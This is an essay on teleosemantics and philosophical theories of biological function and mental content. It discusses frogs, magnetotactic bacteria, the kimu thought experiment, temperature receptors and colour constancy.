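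The rocks in Roloff's title come from a standard objection. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so if selection gives traits their functions, hardness would seem to be for resisting erosion. Garson first replied that selection needs a population, whose members affect one another's chances, and that scattered rocks don't affect one another. Neander then asked him about a pile in which hard rocks grind down soft ones. Garson answered that in a real population most members affect most others. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, whereas synapses competing for a single muscle fibre all affect one another. But critics could meet this condition by putting the rocks in a tumbler, where each one eventually hits all the rest.

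Garson's later definition requires the members of a population to affect one another through their use of shared resources. Synapses meet this requirement because they compete for a place on the same target, but tumbling rocks don't, because they use nothing up. The requirement may not rule out clay crystals, which Garson also wants to exclude, since crystals growing in the same water presumably draw on the same dissolved minerals. The traditional theory has the same problem, because Mark Bedau has argued that clay crystals can copy themselves and undergo a form of natural selection. For an account of targets, it might not matter much if a few crystals have functions, since a thing can have a function, as the heart does, without being about anything.

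Garson's theory also implies that one thing can acquire conflicting functions. Evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while learning gives it the function of pursuing cocaine. Garson accepts such conflicts and points out that the traditional theory also allows them, since selection can favour a trait in individuals and oppose it in groups. If he is right, a natural target can depend on which history we consider, much as the deer was a correct detection for the zoologist and a false alarm for the manufacturer.

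### A new pattern with an old job

An octopus settles on seabed covered in broken tiles, and its skin takes on a pattern of pale squares. Perhaps no octopus has ever worn this pattern before. The pattern doesn't descend from earlier ones, and it hasn't outlasted any rivals, because the octopus produced it a moment ago. Yet the pattern seems to be for hiding the octopus.

Millikan explains such cases by distinguishing direct from derived proper functions. A thing has a direct function because of what its own predecessors did. It has a derived function if something with a direct function produced it as a means of performing that function. For the octopus, the steps are:

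- The mechanism that controls the skin spread because it made earlier octopuses look like whatever they were resting on, so that predators missed them. Its direct function is to produce a match between skin and surroundings.
- This octopus is resting on broken tiles. Here, the mechanism can do its job only by producing something like pale squares.
- The pattern that it produces has the derived function of hiding this octopus on these tiles.

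The function is relational because it concerns a match, not any particular pattern, so it can cover seabeds that no octopus has met. A pattern can also fail to perform its function. If the mechanism produces plain sandy skin on the tiles, that skin is still supposed to hide the octopus, even though it doesn't. "Derived" here is unrelated to derived intentionality, because no mind has to give the pattern its purpose.

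Millikan can treat the kitten's synapses in the same way, as products of a mechanism whose direct function is to adapt the brain to its circumstances. Garson accepts her distinction but finds this explanation of the synapses' function needlessly convoluted. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs derived functions. The octopus example supports Roloff's view, at least for things that appear only once, because retention can give a function to a synapse that has outcompeted its rivals but not to a pattern that has had no time to compete.

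## How do theories of content get from a function to being about something?

A heart has a function without being about anything, so a theory of content needs a more specific kind of function. The main theories all concern signals within or between organisms. They differ on whether a signal's content depends on what it is supposed to indicate, what its users need, or what the system that produces it evolved to respond to.

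These theories all try to improve on the crude causal theory, which doesn't appeal to functions and so implies that Joan's "cat" state means "cat or small fox". This is called the disjunction problem, and it concerns content as much as error, because explaining how Joan could be wrong means explaining why foxes aren't part of what her state represents.

One repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions. In daylight and at two metres, perhaps only cats make Joan think that there is a cat. The state then means "cat", and she is wrong when a fox causes it at dusk. But if good conditions are defined as those in which Joan recognises cats, the theory assumes that her state is already about cats. A list of physical conditions avoids this circularity, but no single list suits every state, since people recognise stars best in the dark. Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford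 Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1987, compares the causes with each other. Very roughly, foxes cause "cat" states only because cats do, whereas cats would go on causing them even if foxes stopped. Functions offer another solution, because good conditions might be those in which Joan's perceptual system is performing its function.

### Dretske and the rat's lever

Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He therefore had to explain how a state inside an animal could acquire such a function, since nobody designs an animal's brain.

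*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) introduces Dretske's explanation with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The warmth bent a strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls this sort of cause, which explains why the door opened just now, a triggering cause. A structuring cause explains why someone connected the thermostat to the door. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house or let the dog out. In an ordinary thermostat, indication is part of the structuring cause, since the engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its curvature indicates the temperature.

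Dretske argues that learning can give an animal's internal states their functions, as an engineer does for an instrument. For example, a rat might get food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on.

- Before training, some state in the rat's brain, C, reliably occurs when the light is on. It has no effect on the rat's paws.
- Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
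- After many such rewards, C makes the rat press the lever.
- C gained this influence because it indicates the light. If food had not depended on the light, the reward would not have linked C to the lever.
- C therefore has the function of indicating the light, and it now represents that the light is on.

If a stray current in the brain later produces C in the dark, the rat presses the lever for nothing, and C misrepresents.

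The account is appealing partly because C's meaning helps to explain what the rat does, through C's connection with the light. Lockery and Stich find that the account fits what neurobiologists knew about conditioning, but they think it is a poor model of human thought. Their objection seems fair, because most people believe that Antarctica is cold and hardly any of them have ever been rewarded for acting on that belief.

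### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske found a case that his starting idea does not settle. Certain ocean bacteria need water with little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into the sediment, where oxygen is scarce. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death.

Whether this is a mistake in nature depends on the function of the magnetosomes. They indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so selection favoured them for both. If their function is to indicate the sediment, they were in error, but if it is to indicate the field, they worked perfectly and the bacteria died without any error in them.

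The same question arises for every sense that works at a distance, even though it may not matter much whether bacteria represent anything. Distant things affect an organism only through nearer ones. When a woman sees a chair across the room, her state correlates with both the chair and a pattern of light at her eyes. Her state must be about the chair, or she would not walk over and sit on it. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content.

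Giving the bacteria a second detector would not settle what their inner state is about. If they also sensed light and swam towards the dark, the state would occur with "magnetic north or dim light", and its function could be to indicate that. In 1986 Dretske suggested that a state has a definite distant content only if its owner can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. A cat can learn to expect food when it hears a cupboard door, then when it sees a tin, and so on. Because the cat can always learn another nearby sign of food, food is the only thing that its state has the function of indicating throughout.

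The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that requiring learning seems to rule out errors by innate senses. Dretske appears to have later stopped requiring learning for content in general, but that brings back the original problem for any detector an animal is born with.

### Millikan and the beaver's splash

Millikan has an answer for innate detectors because she considers how a signal is used as well as what accompanies its production. On her theory, every representation stands between a producer, which is supposed to make it, and a consumer, which is supposed to respond to it. The two can be separate animals or parts of one animal, and selection or learning has fitted them to each other.

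For Millikan, the content of a signal is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the "Normal" way. "Normal", with a capital N, is her technical term for the way earlier consumers performed the function on the occasions that explain why such consumers still exist. This need not be the usual or average way.

When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and beavers nearby dive for cover. The theory finds the content of the splash as follows:

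- The consumers are the beavers that hear the splash, and they respond by diving.
- Diving helped their ancestors to survive on some occasions, and on others it merely wasted energy.
- It helped on the occasions when there was danger at the place and time of the splash.
- A splash at a given place and time therefore represents danger there and then.

A beaver that slaps its tail at a harmless canoe misrepresents, even if every beaver in the pond would have done the same.

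The place and time matter because Millikan thinks representations come in sets, with a rule that pairs each possible signal with a condition. Honeybee dances have a richer rule. A returning bee waggles in a straight run, whose length and direction vary with the position of the nectar. Suppose, to simplify, that each second of waggling corresponds to a kilometre. A three-second run then represents nectar three kilometres away, even if no bee has ever found nectar at exactly that spot.

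Signals in Millikan's theory need not be reliable. Papineau explains why in *Teleosemantics*, using the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the call for an eagle. Suppose that a needless glance loses a monkey one unit of fitness and that a warning about a real eagle saves it a thousand. Even if 99 calls in 100 are for clouds and aeroplanes, looking up at every one of those 100 calls loses about 100 units and saves 1,000. The call still means "eagle", since eagles are the reason for looking up. Papineau does not claim that real monkeys give so many false alarms. By Dretske's strict definition, such a call does not indicate an eagle.

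Considering the consumer also helps with the bacteria. Whatever propels them performed its function in the past by getting them to oxygen-free water. A magnetic field that pointed elsewhere was no use to them, so on this theory the bar magnet causes an error. The theory also implies that the frog's signal isn't about light or retinal images, since neither has ever fed a frog.

But the frog could benefit from catching a fly only if many other conditions were met, such as the presence of oxygen and gravity. Some interpreters of Millikan exclude these by counting only conditions specific to the signal, since gravity is present whether or not the frog's visual system signals. The absence of infection is harder to exclude. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it. This raises the question of whether the frog's state represents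 uninfected food with no crow nearby.

Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and she thinks nothing does. But the light from a fly carries information about food only because most small dark things that move near frogs are edible. If most of them are also free of infection, the light carries some information about that too, which weakens her reply. Manolo Martínez has also published a rejoinder to it.

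### Papineau and desires

Papineau's theory resembles Millikan's, but it gives desires a central place. A desire's content is the effect it is supposed to produce, which is the effect that led evolution or learning to favour the ability to form that desire. A belief's content is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. For example, when a desire for food and some belief together cause a man to go to the fridge, his action will succeed if there is food in the fridge, so that is the belief's content.

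This is too simple, because he also needs to be right about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applies the formula to sets of beliefs and compares the sets to find what each belief contributes. Another difficulty is that people can want things for which there has been no selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia. Papineau could reply that selection gives content to some basic beliefs and desires, and that people recombine the concepts in them to form new ones, but nobody has worked this reply out in full.

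The theory is also meant to stop the regress of interpretation. A monkey that looks up at an eagle call interprets the call by acting appropriately, without a further thought that would itself need interpreting. But acting on a false belief sometimes works out well. In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey quenches its thirst, but its belief has not performed its function, which was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

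### Neander and the distant cause

Neander returns to causes. She thinks sensory systems have response functions. A system responds to something, in her sense, when it is in a causal chain that starts with that thing, so it can respond only to features that affect it. If selection favoured a visual system partly because it went into a certain state when red things were in view, that state represents red.

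On its own, this does not tell the chair from the light that the chair reflects, since the system responds to both. Neander adds a clause to separate them. Slightly simplified, a state R of a sensory system represents that C is present, and not that some nearer cause P is present, if

- selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
- where selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

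The frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to the things that reflect the light, not the other way round. The second condition therefore selects the thing in front of the frog.

The bacteria are a good test of how far along the causal chain Neander's analysis places what a state is about, although she offers it for sensory-perceptual states and it may not apply to anything so simple. The Earth's magnetic field, acting through the local field, causes the magnetosomes to point downwards, and the lack of oxygen in the sediment does not. Under her conditions, the magnetosomes would therefore be about the Earth's field. The bar magnet would still cause an error, but the error would be about the direction of north, rather than about oxygen as in Millikan's theory.

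Price and Artiga doubt that the clause is consistent with the rest of the theory. Schulte thinks it is consistent but gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. Ganson objects that animals judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. Thoughts about tomorrow cannot be responses to it, which is one reason Neander limits the theory to the senses.

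### What does the frog's state represent?

The standard test case is the frog, which snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving, and gets fed by doing so. Millikan's theory implies that the frog's visual state represents frog food, because the mechanism that moves the tongue has the function of feeding the frog, and only the presence of food explains how it did that in the past. Neander's theory implies that the state represents something small, dark and moving, because selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition that the visual system never had.

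Other philosophers have proposed different contents for the frog's state. Nicholas Agar combines all the properties that contributed to selection, so the state represents small, dark, moving frog food. Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why those properties often occur together, which gives something like "a fly".

Suppose a frog snaps 50 times in one evening, at 30 flies, 12 edible beetles, 7 drifting seeds and, because of a fault in its brain, an experimenter's hand. The beetles and seeds are as small and dark as the flies.

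| What the state represents | Favoured by | What counts as an error | Errors in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Snapping at anything that isn't food for frogs | 8 |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | Snapping at anything large, pale or still | 1 |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | Agar | Snapping at anything that lacks one of these properties | 8 |
| A fly | Martínez | Snapping at anything else, however nourishing | 20 |

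Neander's kind of theory leaves room for error, though critics once suspected otherwise because the frog in her account is nearly always right. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch hands and even their own legs.

We can't use Dretske's theory to choose between the rows unless we can say which thing the state has the function of indicating. Fodor raised this objection against theories of this kind in general. He imagined a frog in surroundings where all the flies are small, dark and moving, and all the small, dark, moving things are flies. Whenever it was adaptive for the frog to snap at a fly, it was also adaptive to snap at a small, dark, moving thing. We can describe the function of its detector either way, and if the content depends on which description we choose, the content does not belong to the frog in its own right.

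A second kind of indeterminacy arises even where these properties do not occur together, because selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. Neander gives the example of a population of antelopes in which a change in haemoglobin increased oxygen uptake. This let the antelopes move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and so became healthier. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects. Likewise, the frog's detector helped the frog by responding to small dark moving things, by getting the frog to catch them, and by feeding it.

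Millikan and Neander both avoid the indeterminacy, but by concentrating on different links in the chain. Bergman (2021) says a theory can go wrong either by assigning implausible contents or by failing to assign a unique one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that the frog's state has no unique content. He compares this to vagueness and thinks there are good reasons to suppose that human beliefs are not affected.

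In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Schulte regards appeals to intuition about the frog as dubious and proposes testing theories of content empirically, by whether they assign the contents that the best scientific explanations of vision need. In mainstream explanations, a visual system first represents surface features such as size and movement, and only later, if at all, the deeper properties that matter for survival. This favours Neander's theory, at least for the early stages of vision.

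It might be better to let different contents serve different explanations. A physiologist who asks why the frog snapped at a seed shouldn't look for a fault in the visual system, which responded exactly as it does to a fly. Someone who asks why the frog is thin needs to know that it caught 42 things worth eating and 7 that weren't. But if the right row depends on the inquirer's question, the frog's target begins to resemble that of the zoologist's burglar alarm, which depended on the job someone had in mind.

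### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to show that Millikan's theory can give the wrong content. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu on the hill escape them.

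Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, because that explains how responding to B helped the kimu's ancestors. Yet living kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one at close range. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run into the crowd.

Millikan accepts the result. She says we should separate the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it, since otherwise no animal could see something as food, because being nutritious cannot act on an eye. Carolyn Price defends the same verdict by arguing that it makes better sense of what the kimu do, since escaping snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see red is also a reason to climb a hill, and people do climb hills just to see the sunrise.

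The flag example is less decisive than Pietroski suggests. When a frog snaps at a seed, Millikan describes that as an error about food, and she can likewise describe the kimu's rush to the flag as a fatal error about snorf. Her description is harder to accept for the kimu because nothing inside them treats a snorf-free hill differently from any other hill, whereas a frog's gut at least digests flies and not seeds. The case therefore counts somewhat against Millikan's theory, but not against all theories that use functions, because on Neander's theory B represents red.

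### Cummins on targets and contents

Cummins has a more general objection. He agrees that functions fix targets but denies that they fix contents. He takes error to be a mismatch between target and content, and there can be no mismatch if the same thing fixes both.

An imaginary delivery robot illustrates the idea. It has a place in its memory for the plan of whichever floor it is on. Someone puts it on the second floor but loads the plan of the third, and it drives into a wall. The target is the second floor, because whatever is stored in that place has the function of representing the current floor, but the plan's content is the third floor. If the plan represented whatever it had the function of representing, it would represent the second floor, and we could no longer explain the crash by saying that the robot had an accurate plan of a different floor.

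Cummins holds instead that the plan's structure fixes its content. The lines on the plan are arranged in the same way as the walls of the third floor, and would be even if no robot ever used the plan. On this view, content doesn't depend on use, but it is also very common. If the fourth floor has the same layout, the plan represents that floor equally well.

Millikan's theory can allow for the mismatch, however, because a system's function can fix a rule for a whole set of signals rather than determine each one separately. The target of a bee's dance is the position of the nectar, and the rule fixes what each possible dance means, so a two-second run means two kilometres. The function fixes the target and the rule, but not which dance a bee performs. If a bee runs for two seconds when the nectar is three kilometres away, the content does not match the target, and the bee has danced wrongly.

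Cummins seems to have shown that a theory needs to distinguish targets from contents, but not that functions can't fix both. The remaining disagreement is about where the rule comes from. Millikan also says that the set of signals must have the same structure as the set of conditions it represents, which sounds like Cummins. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that her theory relies on functions to fix content and that this requirement adds little. Shared structure is easy to find, so content depends mainly on which structure the consumers have relied on.

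### Directed at the world, but true or false?

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept most of this biology but deny that it yields content. In their view, simple minds "target, but do not contentfully represent, specific objects and states of affairs". A frog's visual state is directed at flies, and natural selection explains why. But a state can have the function of guiding an animal's responses without having the function of representing that things are a certain way, and only that second function would make it true or false. They think content proper begins with social practices such as making claims.

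In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) find two demands in this objection. A state with content must be capable of being true or false, and it must represent its object in one way rather than another.

Mann and Pain think that Millikan's theory meets the first demand. Her rule pairs a signal with the condition that its producer and consumer evolved to coordinate on, which need not be the condition it happens to correlate with. The signal is true when that condition holds, and whether it is true helps to explain whether the consumer succeeds. If a frog snaps at a shadow, for example, the falsity of its signal helps to explain why it goes hungry. A signal can also be true by accident, if the visual system misfires just as a fly goes past. Critics often assume that such theories add a function to a correlation, like that between smoke and fire, and ask why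 a state with the function of correlating with flies should be true or false. Mann and Pain reply that this describes Dretske's and Neander's theories better than Millikan's.

Michael Rescorla argues that a match between signals and the world, even one that guides behaviour, is not enough for truth conditions. Mann and Pain complain that he doesn't specify what is missing. They have a similar worry about Hutto and Myin, who allow that frogs' states are directed at flies and can fail in a way that depends on their function. If both sides agree about the producer, the consumer and the failure, they may disagree only about whether to use the word "true".

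John Haugeland gave a more definite account of what might be missing. He imagined birds that live among butterflies, some of them poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, and the birds have evolved a yellow detector that stops them from attacking. Because of a limitation in its design, a rare pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off, so the birds leave some edible butterflies alone. Haugeland claims that the birds are not mistaking the stripes for yellow. Every normal bird responds this way, and nothing makes yellow the detector's target except how it normally works, which includes responding to stripes. On his view, real error requires a commitment to objects that behave consistently. A person shows this commitment when she checks a colour by a second method.

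Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might itself depend on functions, perhaps from learning or culture. A more direct reply is that selection favoured the detector for responding to yellow, while its response to stripes made the birds miss food. The response to stripes is a side effect, like the grit that collected in the hollows on a snake's head. So a whole species can be wrong about stripes on Neander's theory, and also on Millikan's, where the signal presumably represents poison and the striped butterflies are harmless.

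Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that physical objects might have no colours, in which case all our colour experiences would be mistaken in the same way every time. She argues that theories such as Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this. A theory that explains content by past success can hardly allow that a type of state has never been right. Its defenders can reply that colour experiences do represent some real property of surfaces, but they would then be using a theory of content to settle a question about colour that most people would expect physics or the study of vision to settle.

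Hutto and Myin's second demand concerns how a state represents its object. A householder may believe that an intruder is in the hall without believing that her nephew is, even if the intruder is her nephew. Hutto and Myin follow Fodor in arguing that selection can't draw such distinctions, since a frog that benefits from catching a fly benefits however the fly is described.

Mann and Pain argue that Millikan's theory does not need selection to distinguish between descriptions of the same thing, and they do not try to show that it can. On their reading, Millikan explains such cases without supposing that a belief presents its object under a description. Roughly, the householder has two separate ways of keeping track of the same man and hasn't yet found out that they lead to one person. If that explanation works for householders, selection's inability to distinguish descriptions is no objection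 to a theory of what frogs represent. If it doesn't, human beliefs need something that natural selection has not given the frog, but the frog could still be wrong about whether there is food in front of it.

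## Are the senses measuring instruments?

A bath thermometer and a hand in the same water both respond to its warmth, so the hand may seem to measure temperature too, only less precisely. If sense organs are measuring instruments, their targets are physical quantities, such as temperature or light intensity, and they are in error whenever their readings differ from the true values. This would suit Neander's theory of content, which appeals to a fly's size and speed, better than Millikan's, which appeals to its being food, because only size and speed are physical quantities.

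Buccella (2022), in *Perceptual science and the nature of perception*, describes a "measuring instrument conception" of the senses and traces it to the beginnings of scientific psychology. In the nineteenth century, Johannes Müller taught that each sense organ is suited to one kind of physical process, as the eye is to light and the ear to vibrations in the air. Wilhelm Wundt trained people to notice and report the simple sensations produced by small, isolated stimuli, and believed that psychologists could measure these sensations much as physicists measure physical quantities. His school also assumed that the same stimulus always produces the same sensation, regardless of its surroundings or the person's state, much as people expect a good gauge to give the same reading for the same quantity.

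Alistair Isaac defended a more careful version in 2014, which Buccella describes. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit one give different numbers for the same bath, 40 and 104, but they agree about which of two baths is hotter. Isaac argues that sensations of heat work like another such scale, running from cold through a neutral point to hot. He thinks their order matches the order of temperatures, so felt heat corresponds in structure to heat in the world. He treats colour similarly. Colours that look alike lie close together in a space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness, and he takes closeness in that space to reflect a physical similarity.

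### What temperature receptors respond to

If any sense resembles a thermometer, it should be the sense of temperature. Akins (1996), in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, argues that even this one does not. According to van Westen (2023), in *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception*, a doctoral thesis that Akins helped to examine, she attributes three assumptions to the traditional view of the senses:

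- a signal occurs when, and only when, a particular stimulus is present;
- relations among signals mirror relations among the things that cause them; and
- the senses neither exaggerate nor leave anything out.

Human skin has separate nerve endings for warmth and cold, and others for painful heat and cold. Van Westen gives the temperatures at which they respond. Warm fibres fire steadily above about 30°C, fire fastest at 40 to 43°C, and hardly fire above 50°C. Heat usually starts to hurt at about 45°C. Cold starts to hurt at 10 to 15°C on hairless skin, such as the palm, and at about 18°C on hairy skin.

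A warm fibre's firing rate rises and then falls as temperature increases, so the same rate can correspond to two temperatures. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rate climbs linearly from zero at 30°C to a peak at 42°C, then drops linearly to zero at 50°C. The fibre then fires at half its top rate at both 36°C and 46°C. Its firing rate alone can't distinguish a comfortable bath from a painful one, as a useful thermometer would have to.

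The receptors also respond to changes in temperature. When the skin warms up, a warm fibre fires in a burst and then settles at a new steady rate. When the skin cools, the fibre's firing rate drops sharply and then recovers. Cold fibres do the opposite. UC San Diego's *What is Represented in the Brain?*, a set of lecture slides on Akins's argument, gives the familiar consequence that tepid water feels colder to a hand that has just been in warm water than to one that was in cold water.

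The receptors do not cover the skin evenly either. *Thermal touch* describes how researchers map them by placing small warm and cold stimulators on the skin and recording where the person notices a change. Early researchers thought that each sensitive spot marked the end of a single nerve fibre that always responded to warmth or always to cold. Ezquerra-Romano explains in *Revisiting a classical theory of sensory specificity* that this became important evidence for the theory that each kind of sensation has its own class of fibres. But the ratio of warm to cold receptors varies across the body, so the same object can produce different signals in different places.

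Akins regards the skin's whole temperature-sensing system as a solution to "man's various thermal needs", such as the need for a warning before heat damages the skin, rather than as a bad thermometer. She calls such sensory systems narcissistic because their signals concern how things affect the animal's own body. For someone who has just fallen into a lake, the rate of heat loss from the skin matters more than the exact temperature of the water.

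Akins also concludes, more radically, that perceptions are usually not about anything, and that aboutness belongs to thoughts instead. Her evidence about the skin's temperature receptors doesn't seem to support this. Like these receptors, a motion detector responds to changes, but nobody infers that it has no target. The evidence shows at most that the receptors' target is not simply the temperature at each moment.

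Van Westen agrees with Akins that the senses serve the body's needs but thinks that they also represent temperature. The first of the three assumptions is too strict, because probably no biological signal correlates with anything without exception. The brain might also use signals from other fibres to resolve the ambiguity of one. Akins foresaw this reply and objected that if the brain added up the signals from warm and cold receptors, the total would depend on how many of each there were at that spot, and the brain probably has no record of that.

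But the brain may not need a total. In 2020, Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues showed that warming activates some fibres in mice and silences others. Mice without a certain molecule for sensing cold lacked the second kind and could not perceive warmth. Mice therefore seem to tell warm from cool by the pattern across both kinds of fibre. That pattern doesn't explain how an animal could tell 36°C from 46°C, although pain fibres would help, since only the higher temperature hurts.

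Van Westen interprets the bursts as early warnings. When the skin starts to cool quickly, the receptors briefly signal a temperature that the skin has not yet reached, which gives the body time to react. If this is right, a burst is a false alarm when the cooling stops straight away. The bursts seem exaggerated only if we assume that the receptors are supposed to signal the present temperature.

### Can one sense have several targets?

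Van Westen distinguishes three things that temperature signals can represent: the temperature of the body's core, of a patch of skin, and of an object outside the body. Only the last is external, and the same receptors can contribute to more than one of these representations. Thinking of the senses as instruments can obscure this by encouraging the idea that each sense has one external target.

Millikan's theory can make sense of this, because different consumers may use the same signal. In rats, the nerve pathway that controls shivering and leads the animal to seek a better temperature is separate from the pathway that lets it tell warm from cool. A receptor in a rat's foot might therefore help signal to one system that the body is about to lose heat and to another that the floor is cold.

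Physiologists used to think that part of the brain worked like a thermostat, combining temperatures from all over the body into a single reading and checking it against a set point. Van Westen describes a newer view, in which separate circuits control responses such as shivering and the narrowing of blood vessels, and skin or core temperatures can trigger each circuit individually. If so, the body regulates its temperature without producing an overall reading of it.

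Richard Gray, another philosopher, proposes a different target, the rate at which heat flows between the skin and its surroundings. On a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because metal draws heat from the hand faster. This feeling is an illusion if the target is the temperature of objects, but accurate if the target is the flow of heat. Van Westen finds the arguments for Gray's proposal inconclusive. It is hard to see how studying the receptors alone could settle the matter, since they respond to the railing in the same way on both accounts.

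### Timbre and gloss

Temperature is at least a quantity that physicists know how to measure. Buccella argues that some qualities people perceive don't correspond to any single physical quantity. One of her examples is timbre, which distinguishes an oboe from a clarinet when they play the same note equally loudly.

Hearing scientists often treat the cochlea, in the inner ear, as a device that splits sound into simple waves of different frequencies. But when an oboe and a clarinet play together, their waves reach the ear mixed, and a list of the frequencies present does not show which belong together. The listener still hears two instruments, each with its own blend of frequencies. Timbre also varies with the other sounds a person can hear, and with the listener's attention, musical training and cultural background.

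Gloss is similar. Researchers spent decades trying to explain how glossy things look by measuring the glossiness of their surfaces. Psychologists now generally accept that perceived gloss also depends on an object's shape, colour, texture, movement and setting. Buccella concludes that single surfaces have no measurable degree of perceived gloss, although she allows that the old measurements remain useful to paint makers.

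Someone might reply that the eye measures a property of surfaces, but badly. Buccella considers this possible, but finds it more reasonable to think that perceptual systems track something for which we may not yet have a concept or a name. This concedes a good deal, because the unnamed thing may still be the system's target. A target also doesn't have to be a single physical quantity. An alarm can be for detecting people, even though there is no quantity that all people share and nothing else has. Likewise, someone who takes an oboe for a clarinet has made a mistake, even if no meter could measure the difference.

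The listener's influence is harder to accommodate. Suppose a violinist and a beginner hear the same chord differently, but both identify the instruments correctly. There may be no fact about which of them hears its timbre as it really is. Their hearing might have the instruments as a target without there also being a correct timbre for it to detect.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta goes further in the case of colour. She argues, and Buccella agrees, that the most fundamental function of perception is to guide behaviour, and that colours belong to the interaction between a perceiver and the surroundings, so colour vision does not detect a property that surfaces have independently of perceivers. She compares vision with touch, because we learn about things by squeezing and rubbing them, which also changes them.

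But a sense that guides behaviour can also detect something. The beaver's splash guides other beavers into the water because it correlates with danger. A gardener who picks only red tomatoes also succeeds because of a fact about the tomatoes. Chirimuuta could accept this and reply that the fact is their ripeness, which doesn't require the tomatoes to be red independently of anyone's eyes. So the example supports the claim that colour vision has an external target, but doesn't show that the target is colour.

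Akins has also questioned the assumption that colour vision is mainly for seeing colours. According to a summary in Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts*, she and Martin Hahn argued in a 2014 paper that information about wavelength has many uses in vision, and that seeing surfaces as coloured is only one of them.

### Colour constancy

A page looks white by candlelight as well as at noon. This is an example of colour constancy, which Michael Rescorla describes as the capacity to perceive a surface's colour as constant despite large changes in viewing conditions. Colour constancy is difficult to achieve because different combinations of surface and light can have the same effect on the eye, so a white ball in red light can produce the same image on the retina as a red ball in white light.

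One explanation is that the visual system recovers the colour of a surface by estimating the colour of the light, using past experience or built-in assumptions, and correcting for it. A camera's white balance is a crude version of the same procedure. On this account the target is the colour of the surface, and a white ball may look red if the estimate of the light is wrong.

A rival explanation, relational colour constancy, requires less of the visual system. Suppose two patches lie side by side, one reflecting 80 per cent of the light and the other 40 per cent. If 100 units of light fall on each, they reflect 80 and 40 units. If a cloud halves the light, they reflect 40 and 20, but the ratio is still 2 to 1. If someone instead replaces the paler patch with one that reflects 60 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. A visual system that tracks such ratios could distinguish a change in the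 light from a change in a surface without working out the colour of either patch. Any representation of a patch's actual colour would come later, perhaps only through deliberate reasoning.

Buccella reports that the relational explanation seems as empirically successful as the first explanation. The two explanations suggest different targets. If the visual system represented every surface in a room as slightly yellower than it is, it would be wrong about each surface's colour but could still be right about how the colours compare.

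Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that scientists who build such models are committed only to the mathematics and some facts about the environment. In her view, describing a state in the model as representing surface colour adds a gloss, which helps people see how the mathematics bears on the ability they wanted to explain. She is right that the mathematics doesn't determine a target, just as the camera's arithmetic didn't. But on theories like Neander's, the visual system's history of selection could determine the target, so it needn't depend on what scientists find helpful.

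Mausfeld (2002), in *The Physicalistic Trap in Perception Theory*, argues that the problem of colour constancy, as usually posed, comes from the measuring-instrument view. If vision starts by measuring the light from each point, seeing a candlelit page as white looks like a later correction that needs a special explanation. Mausfeld thinks the division into surfaces and the light that falls on them is basic to how perception is organised.

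A 2014 experiment by Norman, Akins and colleagues supports him. The experimenters briefly showed people a coloured patch, then a second patch that kept them from consciously seeing the first. The patches were under different lights, so the first could match the second in surface colour or in the light it reflected, but not both. The unseen patch affected how people responded to the visible one only when the surface colours matched. This suggests that people can perceive surface colour without first having a sensation of the reflected light. But the experiment may not settle whether vision recovers surface colour or registers a patch's relation to its surroundings, since that relation could also stay the same when the light changes.

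### Do bacteria and plants represent anything?

Theories that explain content by functions don't usually require anything like colour constancy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations, and Shea's seems to imply that many plants and bacteria do. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that this is far too many. He thinks we should attribute representations to a system only if they help explain something in a distinctively psychological way, and that in plants and bacteria they clearly don't.

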